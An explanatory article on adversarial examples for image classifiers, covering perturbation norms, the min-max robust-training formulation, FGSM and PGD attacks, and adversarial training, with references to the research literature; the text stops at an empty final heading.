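# Where adversarial examples come from: maximising loss over a set of allowed perturbations

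## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within set limits, so that a trained machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual illustration, which appears in Mądry and Kolter's tutorial slides *Adversarial Robustness*, starts with a photograph of a pig. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, labels the photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. Mądry and Kolter then multiply a second image, which looks like noise, by 0.005 and add it to the photograph. The classifier labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence, although a person can't tell it from the original.

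Someone computed the added pattern for this photograph and this classifier, and random noise of similar size does much less harm. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and the factor of 0.005 keeps each from changing by more than that amount, according to *A Brief Introduction to Adversarial Examples*, a blog post that uses the same pig. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out, so the smallest step they can record is 1/255, or about 0.004. No pixel value in the pig photograph therefore changed by much more than one brightness level. The classifier was Inception-v3, a leading image network of its time.

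The change made to an input is a perturbation, written δ. If x is the original photograph, x + δ is the altered one.

### Images as lists of numbers

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the usual convention of representing a grey-scale image h pixels high and w pixels wide as a vector (an ordered list) of hw brightness values, each between 0 and 1. A colour image needs 3hw values because each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue.

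The length of the list is the input dimension, d. MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object, each 32 × 32 pixels, so d = 3,072. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for larger networks, has d = 150,528. We can think of each image as a point in a space with d axes, one per number. A perturbation is then a short move from one point to another, and whoever chooses it has d separate values to adjust.

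### From scores to a loss

A classifier is a function that takes such a vector and returns a label. In a neural network, the function consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, adds more numbers, and applies a simple non-linear operation to the result. These numbers are the network's parameters, written θ.

The last layer produces one score, or logit, for each category. A formula named softmax turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to one:

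pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The predicted label is the category with the largest pᵢ. The pig's "91%" is its largest pᵢ, which people call the network's confidence. The formula doesn't guarantee that labels with 91% confidence are right 91% of the time, though people treat the number as a probability.

We can also use softmax to estimate how far the scores moved. Before the perturbation, "pig" had 91% and "airliner" had at most 9%, so the pig score was higher by at least ln(91/9), about 2.3. Afterwards, "airliner" had 99% and "pig" had at most 1%, so the airliner score was higher by at least ln(99), about 4.6. The gap between the two scores therefore shifted by at least 6.9, while no pixel value changed by more than 0.005.

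The loss is a single number that is large when a network's output disagrees with the correct label. It is convenient both for training a network and for attacking one. The most common choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss, −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct label y. For the original pig, the loss is −ln 0.91, or about 0.09. For the altered pig, it is at least −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, roughly fifty times as much.

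### The same gradient, used in the other direction

Training means choosing parameters that make the average loss over a large set of labelled examples small. Nobody can try all the possible settings of millions of parameters, so training relies on the gradient. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases and the others stay put. If one parameter has a slope of 3, lowering it by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.03. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its slope, recomputes the slopes and repeats:

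θ ← θ − η ∇_θ loss(θ, x, y)

Here ∇_θ stands for the slopes with respect to the parameters, and η is a small number that sets the step length. The backpropagation algorithm finds all the slopes together by working backwards from the loss through the layers.

The loss depends on both the parameters θ and the input x. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker can make an adversarial example by keeping the parameters fixed and changing the input to raise the loss. Backpropagation computes the slope of the loss with respect to each of the d numbers in the image, and the attacker uses each slope to decide whether to brighten or darken that value. In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) describe training as finding the θ that minimises the loss, and the attack as finding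 the change δ to the input, within an allowed set, that maximises it.

The symmetry between parameters and inputs is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d, with the weights w as parameters. The slope of the score with respect to a weight wᵢ is the pixel value xᵢ, and the slope with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ. To raise the score, an attacker increases the pixel values that have positive weights and decreases those that have negative ones. In a deep network, the attacker still follows the slopes but may have to recompute them after each step, because they change with the input.

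All of this requires a model whose output varies smoothly enough with its input to have slopes, and an attacker who can compute them. Neural networks are designed to meet the first condition because their training depends on it. An attacker who lacks the model can often get around the second by training a substitute and attacking that instead.

### Who found it

People were evading classifiers well before image networks became accurate. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research to 2004 and 2005, when Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters. These were linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence from the words in a message. A few well-chosen changes to the text got spam past the filters and left it readable. Spammers misspelled words that marked their messages as spam and added words typical of ordinary mail.

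In 2013 two groups described using gradients for this purpose. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper reposted online in 2017. The detectors used counts of keywords in each file's internal structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, but adding one is easy, so they allowed the attack only to increase the counts. Against a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough for a malicious file to pass. The attack worked nearly as well when they computed it on a substitute detector trained on only 100 files. They also altered an image of a handwritten "3" until a classifier labelled it "7".

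Their neural networks resisted the plain gradient attack better. For many malicious files the gradient was close to zero, so the search stopped almost immediately. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, the attack made progress again, which showed that the files were still vulnerable.

The second group worked on images, and its paper named the phenomenon. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make an accurate network mislabel it. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. AlexNet labelled every photograph in one set altered for that network "ostrich". Other networks, trained separately and in some cases on different data, also mislabelled many of the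 altered images.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, writes that he coined the term while helping with that paper, and that the work of Biggio's group had appeared earlier in the same year. He notes that the field has no agreed definition, and prefers a broad one that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. His photograph of an apple inside a mesh bag qualifies, though he altered no pixels. Most research keeps closer to the original sense, starting from an input whose label is known and permitting only limited changes to it. This is practical because a small enough change leaves the correct label the same, so nobody has to relabel the altered image.

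### Measuring the size of a change

Deciding whether a change is "small enough" requires a measure of its size, and these researchers used different ones. Biggio and colleagues limited the total change across all pixels. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the straight-line distance between the two images, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy limited the largest change to any single value. Each of these measures is a norm, a rule that assigns a size to a vector. Four norms recur in the literature.

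- **L0** counts the values that changed at all. Turning one black pixel white has size 1, and so does brightening it by 0.01.
- **L1** adds up the changes, ignoring their signs. Brightening ten pixels by 0.1 each has size 1.
- **L2** is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary distance. Brightening one pixel by 0.3 and another by 0.4 has size 0.5.
- **L∞** is the largest change to any one value. Shifting every pixel in the image by 0.005 has size 0.005.

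L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change does not double its L0 size, but it is still called one. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once under L0 if any of its three colour values differs.

The four can disagree sharply about which of two changes is the larger. Take a grey MNIST digit with its 784 pixels, and compare turning a single pixel from black to white with shifting every pixel by 0.1:

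| Norm | One pixel, black to white | All 784 pixels, by 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 784 |
| L1 | 1 | 78.4 |
| L2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.1 |

The single white pixel is the larger change by a factor of ten under L∞, but the smaller one under every other norm in the table. A limit on size is therefore meaningful only once the norm is specified. For a given norm, the set of all perturbations of size at most ε is a norm ball of radius ε. The pig's perturbation lies in an L∞ ball of radius 0.005.

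### Robust accuracy

A classifier's ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs it labels correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust models, defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. An input therefore counts as a failure if even one allowed perturbation causes the classifier to mislabel it.

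No one can check every perturbation in a ball with thousands of dimensions, and for norm balls the exact computation is intractable in general, even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images the model still labels correctly. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test images correctly and an attack breaks 50 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 40%, which is only an upper bound, because a better attack might break some of the remaining 40. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. To reduce that risk, Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

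The benchmark's standard limit for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ radius of 8/255, or eight brightness levels per value. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the benchmark's models with ordinary models not trained against attacks. The 98 robust models evaluated at that radius averaged 87.5% accuracy on unaltered images and 53.4% robust accuracy. The most robust of them reached 93.6% and 75.28%, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5% on unaltered images. The most robust model therefore mislabels about 6% of the test images without any perturbation, and the attacks found a harmful perturbation for a further 18%.

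## How is an adversarial example defined as an optimisation problem?

As a formula, the attacker's search for the most harmful allowed change is

max over δ ∈ Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)

As before, θ stands for the model's fixed parameters, x for the input, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. Δ is the perturbation set, which contains every change the adversary may make. The lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues do not fix a single Δ because the right choice depends on the domain. Their examples include norm balls, small rotations, and changes that barely affect a network's internal features.

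This search is the inner maximisation. It sits inside a larger problem, which is to train a model that resists the attack:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the expected value, an average over labelled examples (x, y) drawn from the data distribution, which covers future inputs as well as training ones. The expected value of the maximum loss is the adversarial risk. Removing the maximum gives the standard risk, which ordinary training tries to lower. Because the maximum is inside the average, the adversary can choose a different δ for each example. If the maximum were outside, the adversary would have to use the same δ for every example, which could never produce a higher average loss.

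A small adversarial risk guarantees that few inputs have an allowed perturbation that fools the model. Whenever a model mislabels an input, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Because the loss is never negative, an adversarial risk of 0.05 means that at most 0.05/0.69 of inputs, about 7%, can be perturbed to fool the model. This holds for every attack method, including those not yet invented. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adopted the formula for this reason in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, as many earlier defences addressed only specific known attacks. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside Δ, and it requires the true maximum, which a weak attack may miss.

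### From Wald to neural networks

Mądry and colleagues trace this kind of formula to Abraham Wald, a statistician who studied decision rules that minimise the worst-case expected loss. Robust optimisation applies the same idea to problems with uncertain data. Suppose a factory wants the cheapest production plan that stays within its supplies. If its figures for costs and supplies are slightly wrong, the plan that looks best on paper may be expensive or impossible. With robust optimisation, the factory specifies an "uncertainty set" of values the figures might take, and picks the plan with the best worst-case result over that set.

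In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) framed neural network training as a min-max problem. They gave each training image its own uncertainty set, such as a norm ball around it, and minimised the sum of the highest loss in each set. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already described their training method informally as a min-max problem. Shaham and colleagues derived a similar method from robust optimisation and showed that existing attacks approximately solved the inner problem of finding the highest loss in each set. Solving it exactly was intractable, so they took one gradient step on each image and then one on the parameters, which they expected to double the training time.

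They also pointed out that guarding against a worst case can be equivalent to adding a familiar penalty. In least-squares regression, protecting against bounded errors in each column of the data gives the same solution as penalising the L1 norm of the coefficients. Two years later, Mądry and colleagues wrote the problem as an expectation over the data distribution and approached the inner maximisation with many gradient steps instead of one.

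### Three ways to pose the attack

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation δ that made the network assign a chosen wrong label l to x + δ, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1, rather than fixing Δ in advance. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l) and searched for a value of c at which the attack succeeded. The attacker minimises the loss here because it is measured against the wrong label.

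The problem has three formulations: finding the smallest change that alters the label, maximising the loss within a fixed set of changes, and optimising a loss combined with a penalty on the size of the change. Chan (2020) states in the lecture slides *Adversarial Attack* that all three reach the same optimum when their parameters are matched.

For example, a linear classifier with two inputs might have weights (3, 4), whose L2 norm is 5. A positive score means the correct label, and the current score is 1.

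- **Smallest change.** The shortest route to a score of zero runs directly against the weights and has length 1/5, so δ = (−0.12, −0.16).
- **Fixed set.** With an L2 radius of 0.2, the change that lowers the score most is again (−0.12, −0.16).
- **Penalty.** Minimising ½‖δ‖² + λ × score gives δ = −λ(3, 4). With λ = 0.04, this is also (−0.12, −0.16).

With other settings, the two formulations give different results. An L2 radius of 0.1 lowers the score only to 0.5, so the fixed-set attack fails, while a radius of 0.4 takes the input well past the boundary. Finding the smallest change covers every radius at once, since an input is vulnerable at any radius larger than that distance. The fixed-set form is useful when there is no measure of size, because it needs only a description of what the adversary may do.

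*Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (Chan, 2020) shows that the penalty form can fail altogether for the L1 norm. In the example above, suppose the attacker minimises ‖δ‖₁ + λ × score. Lowering the second input by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts 4λ from the second. If λ is below 0.25, the best choice is to change nothing. If λ is above 0.25, every further unit lowers the total, which falls without limit (or, for an image, until a pixel reaches its limit). The smallest L1 change that reaches the boundary is 0.25, but no λ makes it the only minimum. Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids this by replacing the score with max(score, 0), so that going beyond the boundary no longer lowers the total. With λ = 0.3, the minimum is then at exactly 0.25.

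Neural networks add another difficulty because their losses are not convex, meaning they can have many separate peaks and valleys. Szegedy and colleagues note that their penalty method would be exact for a convex loss but is only an approximation for a network.

### A high loss is not always an error

The 0-1 error measures what matters in the end, whether the label is wrong. It is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, but the jump between these values gives gradient methods no slope to follow, so cross-entropy is used instead. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this substitution suits the defender but not the attacker. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is never below the 0-1 error, so a defender who lowers it limits the error, but an attacker who raises it is not guaranteed to raise the error.

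Their example works with any large number of categories. With ten, the adversary might be able to reach two outputs. In the first, the correct label has probability 0.11, one other has 0.09, and the remaining eight have 0.10 each, so the classifier is right but its loss is −ln 0.11, or about 2.2. In the second, the correct label has 0.49 and a wrong label has 0.51, so the classifier is wrong but its loss is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy picks the first output and misses the second, which is the adversarial example.

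Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker instead maximise the margin, which is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one. They run a separate search for each wrong label and keep the δ with the largest margin. If the largest possible margin is positive, that δ is an adversarial example, and otherwise none exists in the set. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the inputs the attacker finds. Because the attacker and defender now optimise different quantities, the game is no longer zero-sum, meaning that one's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss.

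On leading robust CIFAR-10 models, their attack matched AutoAttack, the sequence of four attacks used in RobustBench. Models trained with it were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training, but without the usual "robust overfitting", in which robustness on new images worsens as training continues. Robey repeated the argument in a thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

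Cross-entropy and the margin can be maximised by different perturbations only when there are at least three categories. With two, cross-entropy rises whenever the margin does, so the same perturbation maximises both. The difference doesn't weaken the guarantee that comes with a small adversarial risk, because a low worst-case loss still rules out an error, although a high one doesn't prove that an error exists.

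### Who moves first

The order in "min-max" matters because the outer player commits first and the inner player responds after seeing that choice. The defender fixes a model, and the adversary then picks a perturbation for it. People sometimes write the problem as "max-min", but that describes a different game, in which the adversary commits to the perturbations before the defender picks a model.

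A case with one input, two classifiers and two allowed changes makes the difference plain:

| | Change a | Change b |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier h₁ | wrong | right |
| Classifier h₂ | right | wrong |

If the defender commits first, the adversary uses a against h₁ or b against h₂, and the error is 1. If the adversary commits first, the defender picks the classifier that is still correct after the change, and the error is 0. If each side instead chooses by tossing a fair coin, and neither sees the other's result, the attack succeeds half the time and the expected error is 1/2. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies form a mixed Nash equilibrium.

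*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two classifiers. Half of the data sits at the point 0 on a line, and the adversary can move it to −1, which fools one classifier, or to 1, which fools the other. The adversary can always make both classifiers wrong on the other half, so the total risk is 1 when the defender commits first, 1/2 when the adversary does, and 3/4 when both randomise. The paper also proves that, for bounded losses satisfying a mild continuity condition, the order of play doesn't matter if both sides can randomise. Randomising helps the defender only if the adversary can't see which classifier was chosen, because otherwise the adversary is attacking a known classifier.

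The defender doesn't always need to randomise, because the gap also depends on which classifiers are available. In the small example, a third classifier that was right under both changes would make randomising unnecessary. More generally, Pydi and Jog (2022) prove in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that for two-class problems under 0-1 error, if the defender can choose essentially any decision region in ordinary Euclidean space, an equilibrium exists in which neither side randomises.

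Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, reach a different conclusion because they penalise the adversary for moving points. Their adversary therefore leaves a point alone when no allowed change would fool the model, and under this assumption they find no equilibrium without randomisation. Their randomised mixture of classifiers had 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive gradient attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

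Min-max is the right order for a model already in use, because an attacker can study the model before attacking it. The order becomes max-min when the attacker doesn't know which model will receive the input. In *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) look for one perturbation that fools several models, and judge it by its effect on the model it affects least. They write this as a min-max problem because their attack loss is low when an attack succeeds. In terms of the models' own losses, it is a max-min problem. Their method substantially outperformed the common practice of averaging over the models.

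### Does the correct label stay the same?

The formula compares the model's output on x + δ with y, the correct label of x, so it assumes that no perturbation in Δ changes the correct label. If an allowed perturbation turned a picture of a 3 into a real 7, a model that correctly answered "7" would have a high loss.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions that researchers had used interchangeably. Here, h is the classifier, c is the true labelling and x′ is the altered input.

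| Definition | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) differs from h(x) |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) differs from c(x) |
| Error region | h(x′) differs from c(x′) |

The standard min-max formula uses the corrupted-instance definition. This agrees with the other two definitions, prediction change and error region, if the classifier is right on the original inputs and nearby inputs share the same true label, an assumption that Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity". Without that assumption, even a perfect classifier can appear vulnerable. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the true label changes at 0, and the adversary can move an input by 0.1. A tenth of the inputs are close enough to 0 to cross it, so a perfect classifier has a risk of 10% under prediction change and corrupted instance, but zero under error region. Pydi and Jog, who use the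 corrupted-instance definition, note that its risk can reach zero only if the two classes are at least 2ε apart.

The definitions can also conflict in the other direction, so that a classifier looks robust when it isn't. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer "yes" only if every bit in a chosen group is 1. Suppose inputs are 100 random bits and the true rule depends on 20 of them. A "yes" example turns up about once in a million, so a learner that starts by requiring all 100 bits, and drops one only when a "yes" example contradicts it, will probably keep them all. An adversary has to flip about 50 bits on average to change this learner's prediction, but only about 10 to cause a real error. Flipping the relevant bits that are 0 changes the true answer to "yes", while the learner still answers "no".

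Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for this reason. The definition is hard to apply to photographs because no formula gives the true label of an altered image. Researchers therefore usually rely on a small Δ, though even norm balls can contain images whose true label has changed.

Pydi and Jog find further differences in how researchers model the adversary. Some let the adversary choose the worst point near each input, while others use a fixed rule for moving inputs, a random rule, or a shift of the whole data distribution in which nothing moves further than ε. These versions agree only under certain conditions. For some unusual decision regions, the set of vulnerable inputs is so irregular that its probability may not be well defined. A standard choice of measure theory removes this problem in ordinary Euclidean space, but they report that neglecting the problem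 had led to incorrect proofs.

### Can a model learn to resist any perturbation set?

Even with a sound definition, adversarial risk is an average over the whole distribution, while a model is trained on only a finite sample. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, study when a sample is enough, for two-class problems and any perturbation set. Their answer depends on the VC dimension of a class of predictors, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and picking the predictor in the class with the fewest training errors is enough to learn it.

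With an adversary, that method can fail even when the VC dimension is 1. The proof uses 3m points with perturbation sets that don't overlap. Each predictor labels the points themselves "positive", but has an isolated "negative" spot inside each of m perturbation sets. No two predictors share a spot, so the class can't label any two inputs in all four ways, and its VC dimension is at most 1. The data come only from the 2m points on which one of the predictors is fully robust. A learner given m examples can't determine which of the other points the data can include, yet any predictor it picks from the class is vulnerable around m points. For every such learner there is a data distribution on which, with probability at least 1/7, its adversarial risk exceeds 1/8. Combining these classes for every m gives a single class that can't be learned this way with any amount of data.

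A predictor that always answered "positive" would be perfectly robust on those data, but it isn't in the class. Montasser and colleagues prove that, for any perturbation set, a class with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable if the learner may return a predictor from outside the class, which is called "improper" learning. The number of examples needed may grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

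Adversarial training usually searches for parameters within one fixed network design, so it is a "proper" method. The counterexample shows that a finite VC dimension can't guarantee success for such a method, even with unlimited data and an exact solution to the inner maximisation. But the counterexample is artificial and doesn't show that adversarial training must fail on photographs. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) later characterised which classes are robustly learnable and described a general learner with optimal worst-case performance.

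## How is the worst allowed perturbation found?

For a linear score, a formula gives the worst perturbation exactly. A perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + w_d δ_d, whatever the image. Under an L∞ limit of ε, each term wᵢδᵢ is at most ε|wᵢ|, and all the terms reach their maximum when each δᵢ is ε times the sign of wᵢ. The largest possible increase is therefore ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), or ε times the L1 norm of the weights. Reversing the sign of every δᵢ lowers the score by the same amount.

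Suppose the input is a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the radius is 8/255. Each value contributes 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, for a total of about 0.96. An image that scores 0.9 on the correct side of the boundary can therefore cross it, although no value moves by more than eight brightness levels. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less, because most of its contributions cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues write the increase as εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. If m stays fixed, the increase grows in proportion to n, while the L∞ size of the perturbation remains ε. The formula assumes that every value has room to move, but a black pixel can't get darker, so the true maximum for a real image can be smaller.

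The same reasoning works for other norms. The largest change is ε times the dual norm of the weights, where the dual norm is the largest change that a perturbation of size 1 can produce. The dual of L∞ is L1, as above. The dual of L2 is L2 itself, which Chan derives from Cauchy's inequality, and the best perturbation is parallel to the weights. The dual of L1 is L∞, because the best perturbation changes only the value with the largest weight. In the example, the weights have an L2 norm of 0.55 and an L∞ norm of 0.01, so an L2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of 0.28, and an L1 radius of 0.5 allows a change of only 0.005.

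### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A network's loss isn't linear in its input, but over a short enough distance it is nearly so. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, measured at x, then

loss(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ loss(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_d δ_d

The slopes now play the part of the weights, so the L∞ perturbation that makes the right-hand side largest is

δ = ε sign(g)

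Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and it needs only one backpropagation pass. Shaham and colleagues derive it from the same approximation and give versions for other norms. The L2 version moves the input along the gradient, and the L1 version changes only the input value with the steepest slope, or the few with the steepest slopes.

FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation for logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Perturbations with an L∞ radius of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The worst perturbation always lowers the score for the correct label by ε times the L1 norm of the weights, so the defender can subtract that amount from the score during training instead of solving the inner maximisation.

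On a deep network, how well FGSM works depends on how accurate the linear approximation is. FGSM made an early deep network mislabel 89.4% of MNIST test images at the same radius, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as evidence that networks behave quite linearly. But the slopes at x can differ a lot from the slopes near the edge of the ball. Mądry and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that was 95.2% accurate. A single FGSM step cut its accuracy to 32.7%, while 20 smaller steps cut it to 3.5%.

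### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. It is called descent because maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative. With an L∞ limit, it works as follows.

1. Choose a random starting perturbation δ inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α, the step size, to each value of δ with a positive slope, and subtract α from each value with a negative one.
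4. Project the result, which means replacing it with the nearest allowed perturbation. For L∞, this cuts any value above ε back to ε and any value below −ε back to −ε. Pixels that would leave the range from 0 to 1 go back to its edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Restart from another random point, and at the end keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8 brightness levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. A pixel that starts 5 levels above its original value and has a positive slope moves to +7 and then to +9, which the projection cuts to +8. It stays there until its slope changes sign.

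Both the step and the projection depend on the norm. The table shows them for an input with two values.

| Norm | Step of size α when the gradient is (3, 4) | Projection of (0.3, 0.1) onto a ball of radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (α, α) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| L2 | (0.6α, 0.8α) | (0.19, 0.06) |
| L1 | (0, α) | (0.2, 0) |

The L2 projection shrinks every value in the perturbation by the same factor. The L1 projection reduces the size of every value by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the total size is within the limit. Other perturbation sets need their own projections, and for rotations the gradient search itself works badly.

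Whether the attack succeeds can depend on the step size. Ten steps of 0.01, for example, can't get from the centre of a ball of radius 0.3 to its edge. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports tests on classifiers for cybersecurity data, which are tables of numbers rather than images. With the conventional step of 0.01, PGD was weaker than FGSM, the attack it is meant to refine. PGD grew stronger with larger steps and overtook FGSM at steps of 0.05 and above.

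A fixed step size can also leave the search stuck in a loop. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) observed that when L∞ PGD fails to fool a model, it often cycles among a few points on the surface of the ball. The steps involve no randomness, so a run that returns to an earlier point will repeat itself forever. Stopping at the first repeat therefore gives exactly the same result, with up to 96% fewer steps. This reduction matters because the usual advice is to allow at least 1,000 steps per image. Most successful attacks need far fewer, with a median of three on an undefended ImageNet model, but some need thousands. A run that has started repeating will find nothing new, though another starting point or loss might still succeed.

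### What 100,000 restarts found

A network's loss can have many peaks within the ball, and PGD climbs whichever one is near its starting point. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random points. They did this both for networks trained normally and for networks trained to resist attacks.

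The runs ended at many different peaks. The peaks were about as far apart as random points in the ball would be, and the directions to them from the original image were nearly perpendicular to each other. Yet the losses at the peaks were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. Along a straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

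Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD does. They call such an attack a "first-order adversary". If they are right, a network that resists PGD should also resist other gradient attacks. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't rule out isolated higher peaks. If the starting points that lead to such a peak fill a millionth of the ball, 100,000 random starts have about a 90% chance of missing them all.

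Restarts can still help when they reach similar losses, because a small difference in loss can decide whether the label changes. On their robust MNIST network, a single run of 40 steps left 93.2% of the test images correctly labelled. Twenty restarts reduced this to 90.4%, and twenty restarts of 100 steps each to 89.3%.

Later tests fit this pattern. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models that use two versions of attention, which transformer networks use to combine information from different parts of an input. Running the attack from three random starts per image raised its success rate on every dataset, but the same models still looked more vulnerable. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) re-tests navigation policies with five starts because a single start can understate the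 worst case.

### Training on the worst perturbations

Adversarial training uses this search for the maximisation in the min-max problem. For each batch of images, the defender runs PGD with the parameters fixed, then updates the parameters with an ordinary gradient-descent step on the perturbed images. With seven PGD steps, each update needs eight backpropagation passes instead of one.

The worst perturbation δ* depends on the parameters θ, so each update to θ can change which inputs are worst. It therefore isn't obvious that training on the current δ* lowers the adversarial risk. Danskin's theorem shows how to compute the gradient of the maximum loss despite this dependence. Suppose the perturbation set is closed and bounded, the gradient of the loss with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with θ and δ, and only one perturbation, δ*, attains the maximum. Then the gradient of the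 maximum loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed.

For example, let the loss be θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1. If θ is also in that range, the δ that maximises the loss is θ itself, so the maximum loss is θ²/2 and its slope is θ. At θ = 0.6, the slope is therefore 0.6. Holding δ fixed at 0.6 and differentiating θδ − δ²/2 with respect to θ also gives 0.6. The maximising δ changes with θ, but this doesn't affect the slope because the loss is flat with respect to δ at its peak.

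Networks don't meet these conditions. Many use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so the loss has kinks where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, since training almost never lands exactly on a kink. A more serious problem is that PGD finds a local peak, not the true maximum. They respond by imagining an adversary confined to a region where that peak is the highest point. The theorem then shows progress against this weaker adversary, but not against one that can use the whole ball.

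A further problem is that Mądry and colleagues infer from the theorem that the gradient at any maximiser gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls, but this can fail when there is more than one maximiser. Suppose the loss is θδ and δ is either 1 or −1. The worst-case loss is then |θ|, and at θ = 0 both values of δ attain it. The gradient with respect to θ at δ = 1 is positive, so a defender following it would lower θ, but any move away from zero raises the worst-case loss.

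The case for adversarial training is therefore mostly experimental. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on perturbed images fall steadily during training. Their CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 3.5% after ordinary training, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, down from 95.2% with ordinary training. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter, reports that adversarial training on MNIST with a radius of 0.1 cut the error under PGD from 71% to 2.8%.

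The chapter also notes that training works better when the inner search is stronger. In an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against FGSM alone. Its accuracy was 90.3% on unaltered images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0% under PGD. One-step attacks such as FGSM produce a narrow range of perturbations, which the network had learned to recognise. Network size also matters. The small networks they trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label.

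### When the search fails

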